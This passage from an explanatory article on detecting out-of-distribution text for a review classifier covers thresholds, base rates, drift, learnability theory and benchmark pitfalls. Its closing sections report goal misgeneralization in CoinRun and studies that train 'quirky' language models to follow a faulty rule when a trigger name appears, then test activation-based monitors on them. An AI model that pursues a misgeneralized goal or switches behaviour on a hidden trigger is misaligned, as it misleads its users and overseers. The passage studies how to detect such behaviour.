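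With SST-2 movie reviews as the familiar data, the same procedure using Mahalanobis distance flagged essentially all of the text from WMT14, a translation dataset, and about 5% of new SST-2 excerpts, as intended. The researchers had used a third dataset to choose the hidden layer, so the method had some help from outside examples.

A threshold also can't be set precisely when the scores take few distinct values, because it has to flag all the texts in a tie or none of them. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applied the conformal p-value to email, with legitimate messages as the familiar texts and phishing and spam as the ones to catch. Asked for a probability, GPT-4o returned only 10 distinct values across the whole collection, so many emails tied. At a 1% target, it caught 56% of the bad emails. Averaging three varied replies per email produced 105 distinct values and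 raised the share caught to 73%. A fine-tuned BERT classifier, with 1,176 distinct values, caught 99.5%.

### When most texts are reviews

Suppose 100 of 10,000 incoming texts are news and the rest are reviews. A detector that catches 95% of news with a 44% false-alarm rate, as BERT Large's confidence did on probable news, would flag 95 news articles and 4,356 reviews. Only about 2% of its 4,451 flags would be correct.

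For half the flags to be right, the detector can wrongly flag no more than 95 reviews, so its false-alarm rate must be below about 1%. In general, if π is the share of news, *d* the share of news caught and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

The table gives this share for a detector that catches 95% of news.

| Share of news | 44% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
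|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 16% | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 19% | 68% | 91% |

This is also why a p-value of 0.01, which measures how rare such a score is among reviews, doesn't mean that a text is 99% likely to be news. That probability also depends on how rare news is.

Small changes in the false-alarm rate therefore matter a lot. Bista and colleagues simulated an inbox in which 2% of emails were bad. Replacing an ordinary validation threshold with the conformal one reduced BERT's false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails, which raised the share of flags that were correct from 71% to 78%.

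A service that processes texts in batches can directly control the share of flags that are wrong, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the *m* p-values in the batch from lowest to highest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *kα/m*, and flags the first *k* texts. Bates and colleagues proved that the expected share of wrong flags then stays below α, again on average over held-out samples. But the procedure can require many held-out reviews. To flag 100 of 10,000 texts with at most 10% wrong, the hundredth p-value must be at most 0.001. With 999 held-out reviews, all 100 texts must score higher than every held-out review.

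### Weighing misses against false alarms

A fixed false-alarm rate takes no account of what each mistake costs. Let *q* be the probability that a text with a given score is news. Accepting the text has an expected cost of *q* times the cost of a miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when

q > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

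If failing to flag a news text is 10 times as bad as flagging a review, the service should flag any text with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being news.

Bayes' rule turns this into a rule about scores. If *g*(s) and *r*(s) measure how common the score *s* is among news and among reviews, the service should flag when

g(s) / r(s) > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − π) / π

With 1% news and costs of 10 and 1, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 99 = 9.9. The service should flag only scores that are at least 9.9 times as common among news as among reviews. If this ratio rises with the score, the best threshold is the score at which it reaches 9.9. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a related result by Heng and Soh (2025), that the best rule for accepting a model's predictions is also a likelihood ratio test.

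Suppose review scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and news scores with a mean of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. These invented distributions give an AUROC of about 98%. The table shows the results for 10,000 texts, 100 of them news.

| Threshold | News missed | Reviews wrongly flagged | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Cost if a miss costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.36 (catches 95% of news) | 5 | 860 | 910 | 865 |
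| 2.26 | 23 | 118 | 348 | 141 |
| 3.03 | 51 | 12 | 522 | 63 |
| No detector | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |

The best of these thresholds is 2.26 when the penalty for a miss is 10 and 3.03 when it is 1. With a penalty of 1, setting the threshold to catch 95% of news makes the overall penalty almost nine times as high as it would be with no detector.

The difficulty is that held-out reviews reveal neither the share of news nor the distribution of its scores. Dietterich describes a partial solution that uses a sample of unlabelled incoming texts. Each sample gives the share of texts at or below a threshold, written *F*. Since the incoming texts are a mixture of reviews and news,

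F(news) = [F(incoming) − (1 − π) × F(reviews)] / π

If 99% of reviews and 98.3% of incoming texts fall below the threshold and 1% of the texts are news, the detector misses (0.983 − 0.9801)/0.01 = 29% of news. Dividing by π, the share of unfamiliar texts, magnifies errors, so measuring 98.4% instead of 98.3% would change the answer to 39%. Dietterich also gives a guarantee by Liu and colleagues (2018), which requires about 300,000 texts to guarantee detection to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence when a tenth of them are unfamiliar, and about 35 million when only a hundredth are. The developers also need to estimate π, which the data don't fully determine.

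### What to do with a flagged text

The costs in these formulas depend on what happens after a flag. If the service abstains, each false alarm leaves a real review without a sentiment label. That may matter little on a site that averages thousands of ratings, but a lot to someone whose only review disappears.

Sending flagged texts to a person makes false alarms less harmful, because the person can restore a real review. But the person has to read every flagged text, including those flagged correctly. At a minute per text, the 4,451 flags in the base-rate example would take 74 hours, while a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate and the same detection rate would produce 194 flags, which would take just over three hours. Dietterich notes in *Anomaly Detection in Machine Learning and Computer Vision* that most applications have enough false alarms to require a person to check each one. The person's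 decisions then serve as labels for improving the detector.

Another option is to pass flagged texts to a slower, better model, such as a prompted language model. Suppose this model accepts 99% of reviews and refuses 95% of news, and its mistakes are independent of the detector's. Of the 4,451 flagged texts, it would refuse about 90 articles and 44 reviews, so two thirds of the final refusals would be right. The second model would have to run on almost half of all incoming texts, and it couldn't catch the five articles that the detector never flagged.

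The service can also collect flagged texts for retraining. Retraining on unchecked texts would be harmful in the base-rate example, because 98% of the texts collected as "not a review" would be reviews. Somebody also needs to read a random sample of accepted texts to find the non-reviews that the detector missed. If the developers refresh their held-out sample using only accepted texts, the sample will also be biased, because the most unusual reviews will be missing. The threshold will then fall with each refresh, and the detector will flag more and more ordinary reviews.

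A service can use the p-value to choose among these actions. Bista and colleagues clear emails with p-values above 0.10, send those between 0.01 and 0.10 to an analyst, escalate those between 0.005 and 0.01 to a specialist, and reversibly block the rest. A review service with similar levels would refuse the rate-rise story automatically and send the awards report to a person. It would accept the plot summary, whose p-value of 0.287 is higher than the mixed review's. Up to 10% of real reviews, or 990 of the 9,900, would still need some human attention.

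### Batches and drift

A group of texts can reveal a change that no single text does. Suppose the detector flags 5% of reviews and 15% of texts from a new source. Most of the new texts pass, and any one flag could be a false alarm. But a batch of 100 reviews would produce 15 or more flags only about once in 7,000 batches, so 15 flags in a batch are strong evidence that something has changed, though they don't identify which texts are responsible.

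Li and colleagues (2026) combine such evidence into a running score. It starts at 1, and with their settings each flag multiplies it by about 6 and each accepted text by about 0.74. The system raises an alarm if the score reaches 100. As long as the detector flags no more than the expected 5% of texts, the chance of an alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs. In one experiment on bank customers' questions, Mahalanobis distance flagged only 18% of the questions on unfamiliar subjects, yet the score reached 100 in 76% of the streams. It reached 100 in about 1% of streams of new SST-2 excerpts.

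In continuous use, a long run of ordinary reviews pushes the test's total so close to zero that a later change in the incoming text would take a very long time to raise it again. A service would have to restart the total regularly, and each restart brings another 1% chance of a false alarm.

Other batch tests can fail because all the p-values depend on the same held-out sample. If that sample happens to contain few unusual reviews, every new text looks slightly more unusual than it should. Bates and colleagues show that with three times as many new texts as held-out ones, Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, gives false alarms about 20% of the time instead of the intended 5%. They also provide a correction.

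Slow drift is harder to notice than a sudden change. Reviews might gradually become longer or start to discuss streaming series. If their scores rise by half a standard deviation, a threshold that used to flag 1% of them will flag about 3.4% (assuming normally distributed scores), or about 336 reviews in the base-rate example instead of 99. If scores drift downwards, false alarms become rarer, but the detector probably misses more news, and people are unlikely to report it. Comparing each week with the previous one may never show a significant difference, so the service should also compare recent texts with a fixed reference sample.

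Bista and colleagues measured how far the false-alarm rate can exceed its guaranteed limit when the source of the text changes. They set BERT's threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate on legitimate emails from the Enron collection, then tested it on legitimate emails from another collection, SpamAssassin, where the rate was 2.1%. They recommend collecting at least 1,000 texts confirmed as familiar and recomputing the p-values on a fresh sample after any change to the model.

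### Abstaining when the input changes

Selective prediction is narrower than anomaly detection because it judges only whether the model's answer is likely to be right. The model answers when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) ran an early test of this on text from mixed sources in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained a BERT model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on an equal mixture of questions like those in its training data and questions from another dataset.

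When the model used its own confidence to choose which questions to answer, it could answer 48% of them while keeping 80% of its answers correct. The researchers then trained a small second classifier to predict whether the model was right, using the model's probabilities and the lengths of the passage and answer. The classifier's training data included questions from a third dataset. This raised the share answered to 56% at the same accuracy, while a perfect choice of questions would have raised it to 75%. The main problem was that the model's confidence was less reliable on unfamiliar questions. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions but only 45% on unfamiliar ones.

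Kamath and colleagues argued that refusing every unfamiliar question would be too cautious, because the model answered 18% to 48% of them correctly, depending on the dataset. The same argument applies to restaurant reviews sent to a movie-review classifier, but not to the rate-rise story, which has no correct label.

More recent work finds that abstention stops helping when the input changes too much. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, trained small language models to find the names of people, organisations and places in company filings. On new filings, one model made a mistake in 34% of sentences, but in fewer than 2% of the 40% it was most confident about. On financial news, abstaining on most sentences reduced the error rate from 59% to between 15% and 25%. On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained a mistake, and none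 of the confidence scores could identify a usefully large group of correct sentences. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports that abstention also became worse at separating easy images from hard ones as distortion increased.

Zheng and colleagues recommend checking for a severe change in the input first, then using the model's confidence only on inputs that pass. For a movie-review service, this order would also separate the two kinds of refusal. The service could use an anomaly score to remove the rate-rise story, then send the mixed review to a person because the model's confidence is low.

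## Why good test results do not guarantee reliable detection

Developers can use held-out reviews to limit false alarms, whatever other text arrives, but they can't limit misses this way. Any useful detector accepts some texts, and another source could produce only texts that it accepts. For example, a detector that accepts the awards report could also accept a whole feed of similar reports, even if it caught every other kind of news in tests.

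Practically every score used to detect out-of-distribution text gives the same value to many different inputs. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved that for any such score, there is a source of out-of-distribution inputs whose scores follow exactly the same distribution as those of the familiar data. The detector then flags the same share of inputs from both sources at every threshold, so its AUROC is 50%.

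The proof relies on a detector reducing each text to a single number. In the invented two-dimensional space from the section on embeddings, the awards report lies at (1, 1.25) and has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 6.5. A review at (5.1, 0) has the same squared distance but lies in a different direction. If a source sent one news article for every review, each at the same distance as its review, this score could not distinguish the articles from the reviews. A different score might separate them easily, but there would be other sources it could not detect.

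The theorem doesn't show that such sources are common, but it does mean that anyone claiming reliable detection needs to state which outside texts the claim covers. The likelihood ratio is the best score for detecting one known outside source, though Zhang and colleagues point out that using it still means losing some ability to detect other sources.

### When a detector can learn from reviews alone

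*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines whether more familiar data eventually leads to a good detector. It uses PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning theory, which describes when a program can learn a rule from a sample. Each situation in the analysis combines a familiar source, an outside source and the share of incoming texts that come from outside. Detection is learnable for a set of situations if one training procedure, given enough familiar data, gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable error in all of them.

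If the set includes every possible situation, detection is not learnable. One obstacle is overlap, where both sources produce the same texts. Suppose 10% of the texts from a review source and 50% of those from a film-listing source are indistinguishable plot summaries, and everything else is easy to tell apart. With π for the share of incoming texts that are listings, the detector has two sensible options:

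- accept plot summaries, with an overall error rate of 0.5π;
- flag plot summaries, with an overall error rate of 0.1(1 − π).

Accepting them is better if π is below one in six, and flagging them is better if it is above. The training reviews look the same in both cases, so they can't show which option to choose.

Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that any learnable set must satisfy. The lowest overall error must equal the weighted sum of the lowest error on familiar texts and the lowest error on outside texts, each minimized separately. In the example, that sum is zero, because a detector that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar texts and one that flags everything makes none on outside texts. But when π is one in six, the lowest overall error is 8.3%, so the condition fails.

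Ruling out overlap does not guarantee that detection is learnable. Fang and colleagues studied detectors built from standard neural networks, including those that use the maximum softmax probability (MSP) or energy. They proved that detection is learnable for the set of all pairs of non-overlapping sources only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Texts of limited length form a finite set, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10⁷⁰ sequences of 15 tokens. A detector could meet the definition of learnability by accepting only texts from its training data, but it would reject nearly every new review until that data included almost every possible one.

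The results showing that detection is learnable apply only to restricted sets of outside sources. Fang and colleagues give an exact condition for systems with one familiar source, such as a review service, provided the inputs lie in a bounded region. Detection is learnable if and only if a single detector can come close to the lowest possible error on reviews and, at the same time, on every outside source the developers want to cover. Adding film listings to those sources can therefore make detection unlearnable when it was learnable without them.

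Another helpful assumption is that every outside text is more than some fixed distance τ from every possible review. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, analyse a detector that accepts an input only if no permitted outside source could have produced it. Under this assumption, the detector accepts every text within τ of a training review, which is the nearest-neighbour method with a threshold of τ. It never accepts an outside text, and its false alarms become rarer as the training reviews cover more of the space that reviews occupy.

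Garov and Chaudhuri proved that, without a gap or a similar assumption, detection can be impossible even if the sources never overlap and the amount of training data has no fixed limit. This disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. A smoothness assumption, that the density of familiar or outside texts does not change too abruptly, can replace the gap. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks happen to have such properties.

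The rate-rise story probably lies some distance from every movie review. The awards report may not, and the plot summary almost certainly doesn't, because full-length reviews contain sentences just like it. This distance also depends on the embedding, and developers who have only reviews can't measure it. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) extended the theory to the measures researchers commonly report and again proved that detection is impossible in some settings.

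### Easy cues in the test data

Researchers usually test a detector on two whole datasets, one familiar and one unfamiliar, which may differ in ways that have little to do with the task. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* measured how easy such pairs are to separate. Arora, Huang and He trained a simple classifier on word counts from 80% of the test texts in both datasets and tested it on the remaining 20%. The classifier ignored word order, yet its AUROC was at least 96.7% on 13 of the 14 pairs and at least 99.8% on all six pairs of sentiment datasets.

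A high score on such a pair is therefore weak evidence that a detector can recognise a review. If most articles in a news collection contain words such as "minister" and "percent", a detector could do well by reacting to those words alone and still accept an awards report that contains neither. However, the word-count classifier's score isn't a strict upper limit. On the one pair where it did badly, made up of news topics from a single outlet, it scored 72.0% and MSP scored 78.9%.

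Unlike the word-count classifier, an ordinary detector has no examples of the outside texts and may miss even an obvious cue. Arora and colleagues showed this with texts that other researchers had designed to expose weaknesses in language models. The table gives AUROCs in percent. Its first row uses movie reviews, and the others use pairs of sentences from a reasoning test.

| Outside texts | Perplexity | MSP | Word-count classifier |
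|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews edited to reverse their sentiment | 53.5 | 63.7 | 77.5 |
| Sentence pairs with "and false is not true" added | 44.5 | 60.5 | 99.9 |
| Sentence pairs with spelling errors added | 43.9 | 57.7 | 98.4 |
| Sentence pairs that differ by an antonym | 4.5 | 55.3 | 97.3 |
| Sentence pairs about numbers | 27.5 | 75.8 | 99.7 |
| Sentence pairs built from templates | 98.3 | 55.0 | 100.0 |

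A program that has seen examples of a fixed phrase such as "and false is not true" can detect it easily. Perplexity did slightly worse than chance on these texts, and MSP only slightly better. Perplexity scored very low as a detector on antonyms and numbers because repeated wording lowers perplexity.

The edited reviews were the hardest for the word-count classifier. Kaushik and colleagues asked annotators to reverse each review's sentiment while changing as little of the text as possible. An annotator might replace one word of the mixed review and swap two others to get "A superb script, ruined by two dull performances". The word counts barely change, and the new text is as typical of reviews as the old one.

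A movie-review service has no reason to reject an edited review, which is still a review and can still be labelled positive or negative. However, the classifier may label it wrongly if it has learned a shortcut, such as counting favourable words. The low scores on edited reviews are therefore a problem for anyone using anomaly detection to catch wrong labels, but they matter much less for filtering out news.

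*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) raised similar doubts early in research on images. It proposed a more realistic test, in which the performance of the detectors of the time quickly fell toward the level of random guessing as the images became larger and more realistic.

Faulty tests can also make detectors look worse than they are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a widely used benchmark that counted one class as outside data although the model had trained on it. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. A news collection used as outside data could cause the same problem for a movie-review detector, because newspapers publish film reviews. The test would count those reviews as missed even though the detector was right to accept them.

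### No method wins throughout

Rankings of detectors change with the data. In the *Classical* benchmark, energy did worse than MSP with sentiment classifiers but better with topic classifiers. In tests by Arora and colleagues, perplexity beat MSP on sentiment datasets but did worse on topic datasets. In *AD-LLM*, different trained detectors performed best on different text collections.

A method's ranking can also change with how developers prepare the model. Fine-tuning made Mahalanobis distance worse at separating one review dataset from another, but better at finding unseen topics within one news source. A developer who picks the winner of a published comparison therefore needs to check that the comparison used familiar texts, outside texts and a training procedure similar to those of the developer's own service.

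Combining scores might help, since a text that looks normal on one score might look unusual on another. Li and colleagues tried this with images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, putting MSP and Mahalanobis distance on a common scale and adding them. The sum beat both scores for some models when the outside images were textures, but it had no clear advantage on two other collections. Adding scores can't help with an input that looks ordinary on both. The awards report might be such a case if "won" makes the classifier confident and the film vocabulary puts the embedding close to those of real reviews.

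### Which texts belong in a test

Researchers disagree about which outside texts to use in tests. Ahmed and Courville, in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies* (2020), questioned pairing unrelated datasets. Arora and colleagues paired datasets for the same task, such as movie reviews with business reviews, reasoning that people usually know what a model is for and seldom submit text meant for another task.

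Their argument is reasonable for a website where people type reviews into a form, but much weaker for an automated feed. Suppose a program sends a sentiment classifier the text of every web page that mentions a film's title. The classifier will receive awards reports, casting news, cinema listings and plot summaries, and nobody will check whether they are reviews. Such texts may be more common in the feed than reviews from an unfamiliar site.

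But the feed doesn't justify testing with unrelated datasets either. A search for film titles removes most articles about motorcycles or interest rates, like the rate-rise story, before they reach the classifier. The remaining texts share much of their vocabulary with reviews, and ones like the awards report and the plot summary might arrive every day. None of the tests of review classifiers described in earlier sections used film news as the outside text.

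The mixture of texts can affect the detection rate more than the choice of detector does. Suppose a detector catches 99% of general news and 30% of film news. It would catch 92% of non-reviews if nine in ten were general news and the rest film news, but only 37% if those proportions were reversed. On a benchmark made up of general news, it would score 99%.

Developers could get a more useful figure by reading a few hundred texts from their own feed and marking the ones that give no opinion of a film. They could then report the miss rate separately for general news, film news and plot summaries, because a single average hides the differences among them.

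Some unfamiliar texts may not need detecting. Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a model should flag a kind of input or handle it well. They think a model should handle mild changes, such as images from a different hospital, and that training it to give low confidence on them makes it less useful. The Yelp reviews are a similar case, since a movie-review classifier labels them about as accurately as movie reviews.

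### The "wrong questions" argument

Beyond criticising benchmarks, Li and colleagues argue that the usual scores do not measure whether an input comes from a different source, and that no small change to the scores can fix this. Their argument about confidence, described earlier, is that uncertainty about which known label applies differs from uncertainty about whether the input belongs with the training data. They make separate arguments about distance and about generative models.

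Distance-based detection can fail because the network has discarded the information needed to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Training did not require it to distinguish cats from dogs, so its embeddings of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. No other distance measure could do much better with those embeddings.

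Mahalanobis distance can also fail when the embeddings contain the information needed to tell reviews from other text, because it adds up differences in every direction, including many that don't matter. Suppose the embeddings of reviews have 768 dimensions and follow a normal distribution. Their squared distances average 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. If awards reports have the same distribution in every direction but one, where their average is five standard deviations from that of reviews, their expected squared distance is only 25 higher. The AUROC would be about 67%, compared with more than 99.9% for a detector that measured only that direction.

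Finding a direction that separates outside data from reviews generally requires examples of the outside data. When Li and colleagues used outside images to choose which directions to keep, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for one outside collection made detection worse on others.

Li and colleagues' argument about generative models also applies to perplexity. As in the case for likelihood ratios, the problem is that a text's probability as a review doesn't show whether it is more likely to come from elsewhere. They illustrate this with familiar data drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and outside data drawn from one with a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives an AUROC of about 86%. A very poor model, which places the centre of the familiar data far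 below 0, gives 92% because it ranks higher numbers as more unusual. If the outside data had a mean of −2 instead, the poor model's AUROC would fall to 8%. A better model of the familiar data therefore doesn't guarantee better detection.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a further problem with densities. A density is probability per unit of distance, so stretching part of a scale lowers the density there without making any input rarer. Two equally valid descriptions of the same data can therefore make different inputs look unusual. This problem affects densities fitted to embeddings, but not the probability that a language model gives to a sequence of tokens, because token sequences have no scale to stretch.

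Li and colleagues also reject several proposed remedies. One is to train many models and treat disagreement among them as a sign of unfamiliar input. But training on more reviews makes the models agree more, even on outside inputs that are as unfamiliar as before. With unlimited reviews, the models would stop disagreeing, and the method could no longer detect news.

An extra label for outside inputs worked only when the outside examples used in training resembled those the model met later. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It labelled bottles and cans as something else but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A "not a review" label trained on general news could fail on the awards report for the same reason. Detection improved only slowly as models grew larger. Even with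 DINOv2, the largest network they tested, a classifier trained on both familiar and outside examples couldn't fully separate the hardest outside collection from the familiar images.

Replies to Li and colleagues' argument have mostly supported it so far. *Position* (2026), a paper on how models should represent uncertainty, cites it as evidence that predictive uncertainty does not separate ambiguity within the familiar data from doubt about whether an input belongs to that data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* calls its finding complementary because it concerns a correctable mistake in one benchmark, while Li and colleagues describe a limit that no detector trained only on familiar data can remove.

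The argument rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that detection fails on ordinary news. Most of the evidence comes from images, often using networks trained only on labelled examples. Text classifiers usually start from a pretrained language model, and Li and colleagues agree that broad pretraining helps. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance missed only 1.2% of the probable news sentences, even after ordinary fine-tuning on IMDB.

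Li and colleagues call for a detector that estimates the probability that an input comes from a different source. Such a detector would not fully meet a movie-review service's needs, because it would still accept plot summaries that read like parts of reviews and would flag restaurant reviews that the classifier labels correctly.

### Whether unfamiliar inputs cause the failures that matter

Safety researchers want detectors to give warning before a system does harm. This works only if the harmful behaviour occurs on inputs that the detector flags as unusual, and it does not always. Arora and colleagues mention a classifier of toxic comments whose accuracy was 34.2% lower on its worst demographic group than on average. Comments that mention a particular religion or ethnic group may be less common in the training data, but they are not a new kind of text, so a detector may not flag them.

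Goal misgeneralization is a more serious example, in which a capable system pursues the wrong goal in new conditions because that goal and the intended one led to the same behaviour in training. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent's task is to reach a coin. During training, the coin is always next to the right-hand wall, so an agent that learns to run to the wall does as well as one that learns to find the coin. If the coin is somewhere else, the first agent may run past it.

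In a project that began with *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Plaut and colleagues used CoinRun and a maze game to study whether an agent could recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for help. Sophisticated anomaly detectors did poorly. A simple rule, asking for help after spending a long time on a level without solving it, did better.

The detectors probably failed because the new levels look so much like the old ones. The coin, walls and obstacles are familiar, and only their arrangement has changed. The simple rule measures lack of progress, so it doesn't depend on how unusual the level looks. But an agent that quickly completes the wrong task would never trigger it. For a review service, the closest equivalent might be a check for labels that contradict the reviewer's star rating, which can reveal a mistake even when the text is ordinary.

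### Looking for unusual activity inside the model

Mechanistic anomaly detection applies scores such as Mahalanobis distance to a model's internal activity, in the hope that this activity will differ when the model produces an answer in an abnormal way, even if the input and the answer both look ordinary. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested this on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The researchers had trained both to answer correctly if the prompt contained a name from one list, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb if it contained a name from another list, such as Bob.

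The tasks included arithmetic, general knowledge and sentiment. The detectors learned from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to separate the two modes on harder questions with names they had not seen. Mahalanobis distance on the models' activations averaged an AUROC of 82% with Mistral and 74% with Llama across the tasks. Detection was close to perfect on several arithmetic tasks, but no detector worked well on every task with both models. The researchers conclude that such detectors may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better tests.

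Sentiment was one of the hard tasks, even though Llama clearly showed both modes of behaviour. The table gives AUROCs in percent, averaged over the models' layers. The last column is for quantum entropy, which also uses unlabelled test examples to find directions in which they vary more than the trusted examples do.

| Model | Mahalanobis distance, trusted examples only | Quantum entropy, with unlabelled test examples |
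|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 | 63.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.7 | 74.6 |

When the researchers combined the layers, quantum entropy reached 78.9% with Llama and 97.5% with Mistral. The improvement fits Li and colleagues' argument that choosing the right directions requires examples of the outside data, though they can be unlabelled. But this kind of detector can't catch abnormal behaviour the first time it occurs, because it must compare a collection of recent examples with the trusted ones.

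An earlier version of the experiment's data also contained a surface cue. Every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every abnormal one contained Bob, so a detector could succeed by using the name alone. The researchers replaced the two names with two lists of 16 names. With Mistral and Mahalanobis distance, detection was then worse or no better on every task except modular addition.

The faulty rule sometimes gives the correct answer, and the detectors worked in those cases too. With Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 83% when the two modes led to the same answer and 79% when they led to different ones. A flag was therefore evidence that the model was in its unusual mode, but it was little help in judging whether the answer was correct.

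A detector can miss abnormal inputs when the normal inputs have also changed. In one set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy, trusted examples and "false" for more than 99% of the hard test examples. With Mistral, Mahalanobis distance on the activations had an average AUROC of 46% on this task. The normal test examples may have looked as unusual as the abnormal ones, because both differed so much from the trusted data. A review service could have the same problem if it started to accept much longer reviews just as film news began to appear in its feed. Both would score higher than the old reviews, and the detector might not be able to tell the long reviews from the news.
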